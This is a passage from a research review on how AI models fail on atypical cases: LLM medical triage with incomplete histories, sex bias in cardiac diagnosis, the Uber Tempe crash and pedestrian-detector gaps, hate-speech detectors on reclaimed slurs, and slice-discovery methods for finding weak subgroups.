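The scale explains much of this. When the models answered freely about the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, they typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up without insulin), getting medical care the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no option for "today", and the graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. They often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which sounds much less urgent. Every free-text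 error on the emergency vignettes got that score.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models gave equally good advice in every format. The models gave new answers in each format, so a difference in score could come from different advice, different scoring or both.

The format doesn't always affect scores in the same direction. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 responses in both formats. No simple correction would therefore turn a multiple-choice score into an estimate of how a chatbot behaves in ordinary use.

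The correct answers are also open to dispute. A physician on Fraile Navarro and colleagues' team reviewed a sample of 23 free-text answers and rated 20 as safe. The physician didn't agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department. If doctors disagree about that, some of the 28 asthma errors may be reasonable judgements.

The format probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT Health did so much better on the textbook emergencies, since Ramaswamy and colleagues asked it to answer with a letter in those cases too. But a stroke is so obviously urgent that the format may hardly matter, while in a borderline case it may change the answer.

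The newer models did badly on the symptoms-only version of the asthma attack in every format. Ramaswamy and colleagues made that version by removing the measurements and keeping the same correct answer. The patient's oxygen level and breathing strength were still abnormal, but the model wasn't given them, so the vignette is partly a test of missing information.

### Typical headaches with incomplete histories

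In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) tested the effect of missing information directly. They generated 1,000 conversations between a doctor and a patient with a headache or facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses, from migraine to brain tumours. A program made each patient fit the formal diagnostic criteria and filled in the other details at random.

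A complete conversation covered 40 features of the illness. In others, the doctor asked about only 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of them, so the least complete conversations covered only 8. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini read the conversations, listed possible diagnoses, and recommended tests, treatment and follow-up.

With a complete history, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5-mini 84.9%. Both models' advice was much less safe when the history was incomplete. The first row of the table shows how often they advised waiting for a routine appointment or managing without a doctor in emergencies that could kill or blind the patient.

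| | GPT-5.2, complete | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, complete | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe triage of emergencies | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |
| Answered that it was inappropriate to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |

A careful doctor who knew so little would consider more possibilities or ask more questions. The models' lists didn't get longer, and they seldom declined to decide on a test. Both did especially badly on subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). If a patient arrives more than 12 hours after the headache began, doctors usually do a lumbar puncture to look for blood in the fluid around the spinal cord. With 40% of the history or less, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in every such case, even when they had listed the haemorrhage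 as a possibility.

Both models still listed migraine and tension headache every time these were the right diagnosis, however little of the history the models had. Their success rate for haemorrhage and meningitis was no more than 50% when they had the least history. A model that defaulted to common headaches whenever it had little information would produce this pattern.

Falling back on migraine can be reasonable when the task is to name the most likely diagnosis, because most headaches are harmless. Auger and Scott used 33 diagnoses in equal proportions, so their cases included far more serious disease than a doctor would normally see. But a small chance of a haemorrhage still calls for urgent care, so the advice to wait was unsafe even if migraine was the best guess.

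All of these patients met the textbook criteria, so none was atypical. Features were missing only because the doctor hadn't asked about them. A model that learned to ask more questions might therefore do much better on Auger and Scott's test without improving on atypical patients.

A hospital study of 21 models found a similar contrast. Mass General Brigham's summary of the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that every model got more than 90% of final diagnoses right when it had all the information about a case. But at earlier stages, every model failed to produce a suitable list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The researchers revealed 29 published cases step by step, so the study also tested how models handle incomplete information.

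### Does changing only the patient's sex change the diagnosis?

If a model has learned that the usual heart patient is a man, it might judge a woman less likely to have heart disease even when she has the same symptoms as a man. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues tested for this in two experiments, reported in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025).

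In the first, they had GPT-4o invent patients with 15 conditions of the heart and blood vessels. Of its 1,000 heart attack patients, 93% were men, compared with about 61% in American data. GPT-4o invented too many men for 11 of the conditions and too many women for the other four.

A prototype could explain this exaggeration. If a model invents the most typical heart attack patient every time, a 61% majority of men becomes 100%. But inventing a patient is a different task from diagnosing one. A doctor asked for an example of a heart attack patient might describe a man and still diagnose women correctly.

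In the second experiment, Krieger and colleagues took 50 real patient notes and made a male and a female version of each. GPT-4o listed ten possible diagnoses for each version, 100 times. The rank of the correct diagnosis differed significantly between the two versions in 11 notes. It was lower for the woman in eight of these and lower for the man in three.

Most of the differences were small. Coronary artery disease had an average position of 3.03 for men and 3.06 for women, and one type of heart attack had an average position of 2.0 for men and 2.8 for women. The largest gap was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, at 6.2 for men and 9.1 for women. These aneurysms are more common in men, so a perfectly calibrated model would also rank them somewhat lower for women.

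The split of eight to three is weak evidence of a general bias against women. If each of the 11 differences had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. More specifically, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic higher for women in four of the 11 notes. For a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, it ranked anxiety or panic 6.5 on average in the female version and 8.1 in the male one. Doctors make the same mistake, so the model may have learned it from their writing.

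The symptoms were identical in both versions, so this experiment can't show whether models do worse on symptoms that are more common in women. Doctors still dispute how much women's heart symptoms differ from men's.

Results for later models conflict. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of sex in ChatGPT Health, but the model made too few errors to rule one out. In Auger and Scott's headache emergencies, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe triage advice to 23.5% of women and 7.3% of men. However, each transcript described a different invented patient, so the women may have had harder cases by chance. Swapping the sex in the same transcripts would show whether it caused the difference.

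### The nearest thing to a matched comparison

Researchers would have to compare typical and atypical cases of the same disease, with equally complete information about each, to find out whether atypicality itself causes errors. No such comparison seems to exist for late-2026 models, but two benchmarks come fairly close.

The first, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), consists of 5,383 pairs of invented patients. To make each pair, a language model took a case of one disease and replaced the features that distinguish it from a rival disease with features of the rival. The rest of the patient's story stayed the same, but the correct diagnosis changed. Among the pairs whose original patient a model had diagnosed correctly, GPT-5 gave the altered patient the old diagnosis in 52% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%.

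GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the originals correctly, and it got both patients right in 15.8% of all pairs. So in the pairs where it diagnosed the original correctly, it also got the altered patient right only 29% of the time. In another 19% of those pairs, it gave a third diagnosis.

The altered patient is a plausible stand-in for an atypical one because much of the story still fits the original disease, as when a patient has chameleon features. The results suggest that models often rely on overall resemblance and give too little weight to the few details that should decide the diagnosis.

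But the two patients in a pair have different diseases. If GPT-5 misses the disease in the altered patient, we don't know whether it would have recognised the same disease in a typical patient. Adding a third version of each case, with a typical example of the rival disease, would let us check.

The cases may also be ambiguous. Chen and colleagues chose originals for which the two diagnoses were almost equally probable, and GPT-5 got nearly half of these wrong even before they were altered. They accepted an altered case if at least two of three language models judged that it pointed to the new disease. But four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% of them valid.

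The second benchmark uses real patients. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the records of 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital into an interactive test. The model starts with what was known on arrival, orders tests one at a time, and decides when to give a diagnosis. The paper counts 1,887 patients as atypical because their first recorded complaint was something else, such as breathlessness, palpitations or weakness, and chest pain appeared only in a later note. Of these patients, 18.8% had a condition that needed immediate treatment, compared with 15.8% of the others.

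These records could support a matched comparison of, for example, heart attacks with and without chest pain as the first complaint. But Wu and colleagues' main results don't separate typical from atypical patients. They tested the models on 400 of the patients, of whom 139 had a time-critical condition. If the share of atypical patients among those 139 was the same as in the full collection, only about 33 were atypical, spread over several diseases. The full collection should have about 355 atypical patients, which would be enough for a useful comparison.

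Even that comparison would leave out the patients who matter most here, those whose heart attacks were painless throughout, because everyone in the collection had chest pain recorded at some point.

Wu and colleagues' results also show why typical cases are needed for comparison. They tested ten models that anyone can download, and the models correctly diagnosed only 45% of cases of one major type of heart attack. This type usually shows clearly on an electrocardiogram, and all the patients had chest pain. If the same models scored 45% on painless heart attacks, it would be wrong to blame the lack of pain. The models often relied on a single result. In the heart attacks they got wrong, they typically looked at about one of the three available troponin tests, although troponin may still be normal early in a heart attack.

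*MIMIC-RD* (2026) offers a further hint that models find typical cases easier. It reports that when models correctly diagnosed patients with rare diseases, the patients' features overlapped substantially with the documented profile of their disease. But the comparison spans many diseases, and a more detailed patient record has more features that can match the profile, so more complete information could produce the same result.

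### What newer models do better

Newer models are clearly better at diagnosis when the information is complete. In the study of 21 models, more recent ones generally did better on a score that combined several stages of a case, from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5.2 scored 97.5% on complete headache histories, which leaves little room for improvement on that task. But a lead over GPT-5-mini partly reflects size rather than age, and a service for the public may run on the smaller model, as ChatGPT Health did when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it.

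Progress on triage is less clear. On the basic variants of the 60 vignettes, 80.0% of ChatGPT Health's answers were acceptable, compared with 81.8% for the six newer models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested. On the basic variants of the four emergency vignettes, ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of the four (25%), so the newer models' 17% is only slightly better. Comparing the 17% with the 51.6% would exaggerate the improvement, because the 51.6% includes all 16 variants of each vignette.

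Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two models on all 16 variants of the symptoms-only emergencies. The table shows how often each system recommended the emergency department.

| System | Asthma, symptoms only | Ketoacidosis, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The symptoms-only asthma attack accounted for 15 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors. GPT-5.2 made no errors on it, so language models of early 2026 didn't have to fail on this patient. But Claude Opus 4.6, also a large model, did worse than ChatGPT Health on ketoacidosis, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be safer on every kind of emergency.

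The same is true of the chest pain patients. Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score of Wu and colleagues' ten models and was right about half the time, but it missed 30% of the time-critical conditions, while the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed 24.5%. The difference is only about eight patients, so it may be chance, but the newer model did no better on these conditions.

Four emergency physicians tested in the same environment missed 33.6% of the time-critical conditions, more than several of the models did. This doesn't show that those models are safer than doctors in practice, because the physicians worked in China with machine-translated American records and an unfamiliar program. Their individual miss rates also ranged from 25.6% to 50%.

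Whether newer models do better on atypical presentations is unknown. GPT-4's poor results on 25 such cases are too old to describe current models, and there seem to be no published results for later models on the same cases. The other studies don't cover the strongest models of late 2026 either. Wu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, only to grade other models' answers. These newer models may well recognise more painless heart attacks than GPT-4 did, but better scores on complete textbook cases can't establish that, because a model could get every textbook case right and still miss atypical presentations.

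## Does the same failure occur outside medicine?

Pedestrian detectors, the programs that find people in a car's camera images, miss children more often than adults. Programs that moderate online posts often make the opposite error, mistaking harmless text for abuse because it contains abusive words. Both errors resemble those in medicine, but their causes are only partly the same. In the best-known crash of a self-driving car, recognition was only one of several things that failed.

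### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator behind the wheel.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructs the seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The driving system labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of objects with that label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. The system assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it treated them as stationary.

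Whenever a label changed, the system discarded the object's previous positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
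| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman in time but never labelled her a pedestrian. Most times it changed her label, it treated her as a stationary object with no tracking history. When a label lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle would, but she was walking across the road.

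Even the right label might not have been enough, because the system didn't assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could predict that they would cross, but only from their movement and only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The common summary that the car couldn't recognise people outside crosswalks is therefore too simple. The NTSB attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk in one passage, but writes in another that the system could identify pedestrians and merely didn't account for jaywalking.

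The bicycle may have acted like a chameleon feature, since it is a main sign of a different category, but that is a guess from a single crash. The missing goal is a clearer fault, and it resulted from a design decision rather than from learning from too few examples. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks.

The system also relied on the label more than it needed to. If it had kept the woman's earlier positions, it could have detected that something was crossing the road without identifying it. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions and added crossing as a possible goal. In Uber's own simulation, the September 2018 software recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, but the simulation doesn't show which change was responsible.

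### Braking and supervision

Uber's automated driving system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use.

The system could still have slowed the car before the impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent stops. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The car was still doing 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, a fiftieth of a second before impact.

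Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, often because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that late recognition didn't have to be fatal.

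The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one. It also pointed out that people are very bad at watching an automated system for failures, especially when it seldom fails.

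### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Tests on recorded street scenes can measure how often detectors miss people, which a crash can't. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four collections of pictures, in which they labelled 19,524 pedestrians as adults and 591 as children.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
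| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

The best detectors had the largest relative gap between children and adults. In another case of hidden stratification, Cascade RCNN's miss rate was five times as high for children as for adults, but its overall miss rate was below 6% because children made up only 3% of the pedestrians. At night, the eight detectors missed an average of 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults, although the night-time pictures had only about 70 children.

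Detectors may miss children because they are small, rather than because they are unusual in the data. Li and colleagues found that the people whom detectors missed tended to take up less of the picture, and adults further down the road also appear small. Comparing children with adults who appear equally tall would help to separate the two explanations.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities and compared miss rates by pose. At a fairly low confidence threshold, the average miss rate was 22.5%. It was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for those with their legs apart or bent. It was also 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the car, and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. When they checked for size, the gaps had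 the same direction among pedestrians who appeared large in the picture.

Rarity doesn't explain these gaps well. Three quarters of the pedestrians had straight arms, but detectors missed them 4.9 percentage points more often than people with a bent elbow. People seen from behind were slightly less common than people seen from the side, yet detectors missed them least. Straight arms, closed legs and a side view may make people harder to detect because each makes a person's outline narrower and more like a post. The side view matters most for safety because people crossing the road are usually side-on to the car. Khoshkdahan and colleagues didn't test people who were crouching or lying down, who are atypical in a stronger sense.

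Miss rates for wheelchair users are harder to find, partly because the usual driving datasets don't distinguish them from other pedestrians. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) reports a similar lack of age labels. For *PMMA* (2026), Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park and retrained seven detectors on the images. The best detector scored 49.5% on average precision, which measures both finding people and labelling them correctly. But the detectors had to tell apart nine categories, including a person pushing an empty wheelchair and a person pushing an occupied one. A detector that confused those two would score lower even though it had found people the car should stop for. The volunteers were also graduate students who don't normally use these aids.

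Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, objected to Li and colleagues' study because real cars don't necessarily depend on a camera alone, according to Biometric Update's *autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*. The objection is fair, but extra sensors don't guarantee that a car will detect a person. The car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In 2025, Zoox, another driverless-car company, recalled software that could let a car move after failing to detect a person right beside it, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect a Person Right Next to the Vehicle*.

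Tests of ordinary cars with automatic braking cover the whole system, but they compare types of pedestrian less carefully. In *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), a report by the American motoring association AAA, cars travelling at 20 mph avoided an adult dummy 40% of the time and a child dummy 11% of the time, but the child dummy ran out into the road, which gave the cars less time to react. Braking systems have since improved. In AAA's night-time tests, avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

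In the same 2025 tests, high-visibility clothing helped some cars detect a pedestrian at night and made others miss the pedestrian completely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, got a similar result with three 2023 cars, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester (as listed by Automotive Dive). Two of the cars hit a mannequin, according to Government Technology's *Pedestrians May Go Unseen by Automated Crash Systems*. A person in reflective strips is easy for a human driver to see but may look unlike the pedestrians a detector was trained on. We therefore can't rely on human judgement alone to predict which cases will be atypical for a model.

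### Abuse without slurs, and slurs without abuse

Both abusive and harmless text include atypical cases. Some abuse contains no slur, and some harmless text contains one, for example when a victim quotes an insult to object to it.

Functional tests examine these cases separately. Each test is a group of short texts of one kind, all with the same correct label. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used earlier research and interviews with civil society groups to choose 29 abilities that a hate-speech detector should have, then wrote tests for them. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a detector should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza". A detector that only looks for the word "hate" would flag both.

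*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages. It keeps the harmless texts that share words with hate speech. Most of the languages have no direct equivalent of reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, so it leaves these out.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) used HateCheck to test three language models with several definitions of hate speech. The table shows average error rates, and "under" marks kinds of text that weren't among a model's twelve worst.

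| Kind of text | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse that uses a slur | under 6% | 39% | under 20% |
| Abuse that is only implied | under 6% | 42% | 29% |
| Abuse with extra spaces added | 8% | 33% | 25% |
| Harmless use of a reclaimed slur | 71% | under 24% | 48% |
| Quoting hate in order to oppose it | 94% | 77% | 85% |

Flan-T5 missed implied abuse more often than abuse with slurs, by at least nine points, as we would expect if it recognised abuse mainly by its slurs. But Mistral missed almost as much abuse with slurs as without, and Llama-3 seldom missed either. All three models did worst on text that quoted hate to oppose it.

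Llama-3 labelled only 6% of harmless swearing as hateful, so it wasn't simply calling everything hateful. It may have used hostile wording as a shortcut, as medical models used chest drains to detect collapsed lungs.

These three models are now old. A more recent paper, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), tested four systems built for moderation and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs and had been judged by at least five members of the relevant community. No system reliably agreed with the community, and being built for moderation made little difference. All eight did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

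Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The definitions could influence only systems that take their policy from the prompt. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the paper doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

Part of the disagreement may come from missing information. The community members were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but a moderation program often has only the post. The same sentence can be friendly or abusive depending on who writes it. If nothing in the post identifies the author, the case is incomplete rather than atypical, and even a better model couldn't be sure of the answer. Chance and Chang also counted any "unsafe" verdict from LlamaGuard 3 as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although a post can be unsafe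 for other reasons.

### True labels, delays and deliberate disguise

In medicine, the true label may arrive late or never, whereas a pedestrian can almost always be identified afterwards from the recording. A dangerous failure to detect a pedestrian can also become obvious within seconds. But if the car fails to detect someone who isn't in its way, nothing happens, and the error goes unnoticed unless somebody checks the recording. Crash records therefore leave out many errors that did no visible harm, as hospital registers do.

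Abusive language may have no single true label to learn. The dataset Chance and Chang used records every community member's answer without marking one as correct, so they had to combine the answers before they could score the systems. Waiting longer wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Errors can also stay hidden, because other users can't object to the removal of a post they never saw.

The unusual cases also differ in whether someone made them unusual on purpose. A painless heart attack and a child in the road are atypical by accident, but a person who puts spaces inside a slur may be trying to get it past a detector. *SoftHateBench* (2026) covers a subtler form, hostility worded to comply with a moderation policy.

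When people deliberately disguise what a model is meant to catch, the mix of subtypes depends on the model itself, whereas painless heart attacks don't become more common when doctors learn to recognise painful ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 abusive posts are plain and 100 have altered spelling, and that a filter blocks 95% of the first kind and 60% of the second. It lets 85 posts through. If the people who wrote the 855 blocked plain posts alter the spelling and try again, another 342 get through, making 427 in total. The filter still blocks the same share of each kind, but about five times as much abuse gets past it. If the developer retrains it on altered spellings, those people can switch to another disguise.

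The distinction has exceptions. Patients sometimes hide drug use or suicidal thoughts, although ChatGPT Health's crisis banner failed even on patients who had stated such thoughts openly. Moderators see disguised abuse, but also posts by people who aren't trying to evade anything, such as friends using a reclaimed slur. A stricter filter might catch more of the abuse but also remove more of the harmless posts. According to Chance and Chang, research on moderation has focused much more on harmful text that gets through than on harmless text that is removed.

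## How can models be tested on atypical cases?

A model can score well on average but poorly on a particular subtype, so testers have to know which subtypes to score separately and collect enough cases of each. Both steps are difficult for atypical presentations, because the subtype may be unnamed and have few recorded cases.

### Labelling, auditing and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three procedures for finding subtypes that a model handles poorly. All three use only the test data, so nobody has to relabel the much larger training set.

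Schema completion means labelling subtypes in advance. An expert lists the forms a disease can take, a radiologist marks which form each test image shows, and the developer scores the model on each form. Testing this way revealed the hip classifier's weakness on subtle fractures. If a professional body published the list, every developer could report results for the same subtypes. But the procedure misses any form the expert left out. Labelling every form also takes a long time, and new treatments or diseases can make the list out of date.

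In error auditing, a radiologist looks through the model's missed cases and false alarms for something they have in common, then labels only the subtypes that look suspicious. This takes less work than labeling every subtype, and it can reveal one that nobody had thought to list, such as collapsed lungs without drains. But the auditor has to notice the pattern, and a rare subtype may cause too few errors to form one. If a model misses 60 heart attacks and five of them are the only painless ones in the test set, it has failed on every painless case, but an auditor could easily overlook those five.

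Clustering leaves the first search to software. For each class, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the list of numbers that the network computes for each test image just before its output. They then used k-means, a standard method that divides points into k groups, each around its own centre:

1. Divide the images into two groups, then into three, four and five.
2. For each division, ignore groups of 100 images or fewer and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
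3. Of the four resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are furthest apart.

A person then has to work out how the two groups differ. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a radiologist would probably have spotted the difference. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other, and worn joints in 12% and 8%. Clustering can only separate subtypes that the network represents differently. In the last layer, missed cases of every kind may end up together among the healthy ones.

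### Domino and its successors

One way round this is to cluster with a different model's representation. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, used models trained on images or recordings paired with text. Their software, also called Domino, looks for groups of cases that resemble each other and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. It chooses the groups to maximise the sum, over all cases, of

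log Σⱼ P(j) × P(z|j) × P(y|j)^γ × P(ŷ|j)^γ

Here P(j) is group j's share of the cases, z is the case's representation, y is its true label and ŷ is the classifier's prediction. A larger γ gives more weight to the kind of error and less to resemblance. Domino then names each group by subtracting the class's average representation from the group's and picking the phrase whose representation best matches the difference.

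To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 problems, each with a known group on which the model did poorly. The weakness came from a rare subtype (1% to 10% of its class), a shortcut or wrong labels. Domino found the group in 36% of the problems, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. With photographs, Domino ranked the right name first for about 35% of the rare subtypes. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security. Their warning seems right, since Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known weak groups.

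The choice of representation mattered most for rare subtypes and wrong labels. On photographs, the classifier's own representation did nearly 15 percentage points worse than the best alternatives, but the gap was much smaller for shortcuts. A classifier has to represent any cue it relies on, which may be why simple clustering succeeded with the chest drains.

A group can also look convincing without being a real weakness. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object. The students described what each group had in common, and the researchers tested the descriptions on other photographs that matched them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on those photographs than on photographs of the object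 in general. Of the descriptions based on Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for another program, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors.

How well a description fitted its group was almost unrelated to whether it was correct, probably because the software selects for errors. Suppose a model misses 20% of broccoli, on pizza or elsewhere. If the software groups the missed pictures of broccoli on pizza, pizza will look like the problem. The three students who saw the same group all agreed on its description only a quarter of the time. Testers should therefore treat any description as a guess and check it on new cases.

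Later methods try to help with this. Some groups are noise, so *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks the groups it finds by how alike the cases in each group are and how consistently the model makes the same mistake on them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with toxic text, has a person check whether particular cases belong to a group.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, added radiologists' reports and image records to Domino's input. They made classifiers fail on a known group of chest X-rays, then measured what share of the ten images that best represented a discovered group belonged to the known one. When the weakness was a shortcut, the score rose from 57% with images alone to 64% with image records added. When it was a rare subtype, the score rose from 62% with images alone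 to 91% with the records alone. But the rare subtype was X-rays taken from the side, and the records include the view, so they already identified the group. Wrong labels were the hardest problem. For these, most kinds of input gave better results when the weak group made up 30% of the test set instead of 20%, and many atypical presentations are far rarer than 20%.

### What the discovered groups have in common

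Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) reported the largest of these medical tests in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. A simplified version of Domino divided the 22,281 test images into 15 groups. The classifier's sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, but only from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and X-ray view.

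The wider range is partly a product of the method, because the software used the classifier's own predictions to form the groups. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the classifier reported an enlarged heart in nearly everyone, so it correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy patients. Any group selected for its positive predictions will show the same pattern. A more useful finding is that in a group made up largely of heavy men, the classifier caught about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. A hospital could have a specialist read that group's X-rays.

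Many of the groups reflected how the X-ray was taken rather than the form of the disease, and some had no clear explanation. In two groups of patients with tubes or other devices, sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

Halimi and colleagues used only the image signal to find outliers among X-rays. They broke each image into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform, then averaged the strength of the patterns at each level of detail to get a profile. They grouped X-rays with similarly shaped profiles and combined all groups of fewer than ten images into one set of outliers. For fluid around the lungs in one American collection, the classifier's AUC was 0.645 on the outliers and 0.835 overall. It was at least 0.824 for every group based on age, sex or view.

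They ran nine such tests, covering three conditions in each of three collections that the classifiers hadn't trained on. The outliers scored below average in seven tests and above average in two, so an unusual profile is a warning but doesn't always mean poor performance. The method is suited to finding unusual equipment or image processing, but an unusual form of pneumonia photographed on an ordinary machine might have an ordinary profile.

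The CAPRA method, which Li and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Metadata*, is closer to labelling in advance. The tester names attributes such as age, camera and image quality, and the software estimates from the image any that the records don't contain. It then corrects its estimates using a small set of images with known attributes. CAPRA's groups matched the main recorded attribute for 83% of retinal photographs and 82% of skin images, compared with 38% and 29% for groups based on the image alone. On chest X-rays, CAPRA's groups did no better (71% against 72%).

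CAPRA was less accurate at measuring the size of a weakness. For retinal photographs, it overestimated the gap between groups, giving 19.0 points instead of the 4.9 found with the recorded attribute. For skin images, it underestimated the gap, giving 10.8 points instead of 33.4. Using its groups in training still raised accuracy on the worst group in 14 of 15 comparisons. But the attributes Li and colleagues chose don't include forms of a disease, and CAPRA can't find a form that nobody has named.

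None of these methods removes the need for labelled atypical cases. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificially damaged pictures but generally failed on natural changes, such as a new place or a different group of people.

### Tests made of written cases

For language models, a tester can write the unusual cases instead of searching for them. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 cases in two versions each. One version was a clean clinical summary. The other added one of six complications, with 40 cases for each:

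- irrelevant detail
- everyday language in place of medical terms
- a patient whose account contradicts the test results
- emotional language
- events told out of order
- a change of age, sex or place of residence

The models performed similarly on the clean versions, with five of the seven judging urgency correctly in 39 of 40 cases. They differed much more when the patient contradicted the test results. GPT-5 reversed 27% of the answers it had got right on the clean versions, and DeepSeek reversed 6%. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reversed 27%, which rose to 50% after extra training on medical text.

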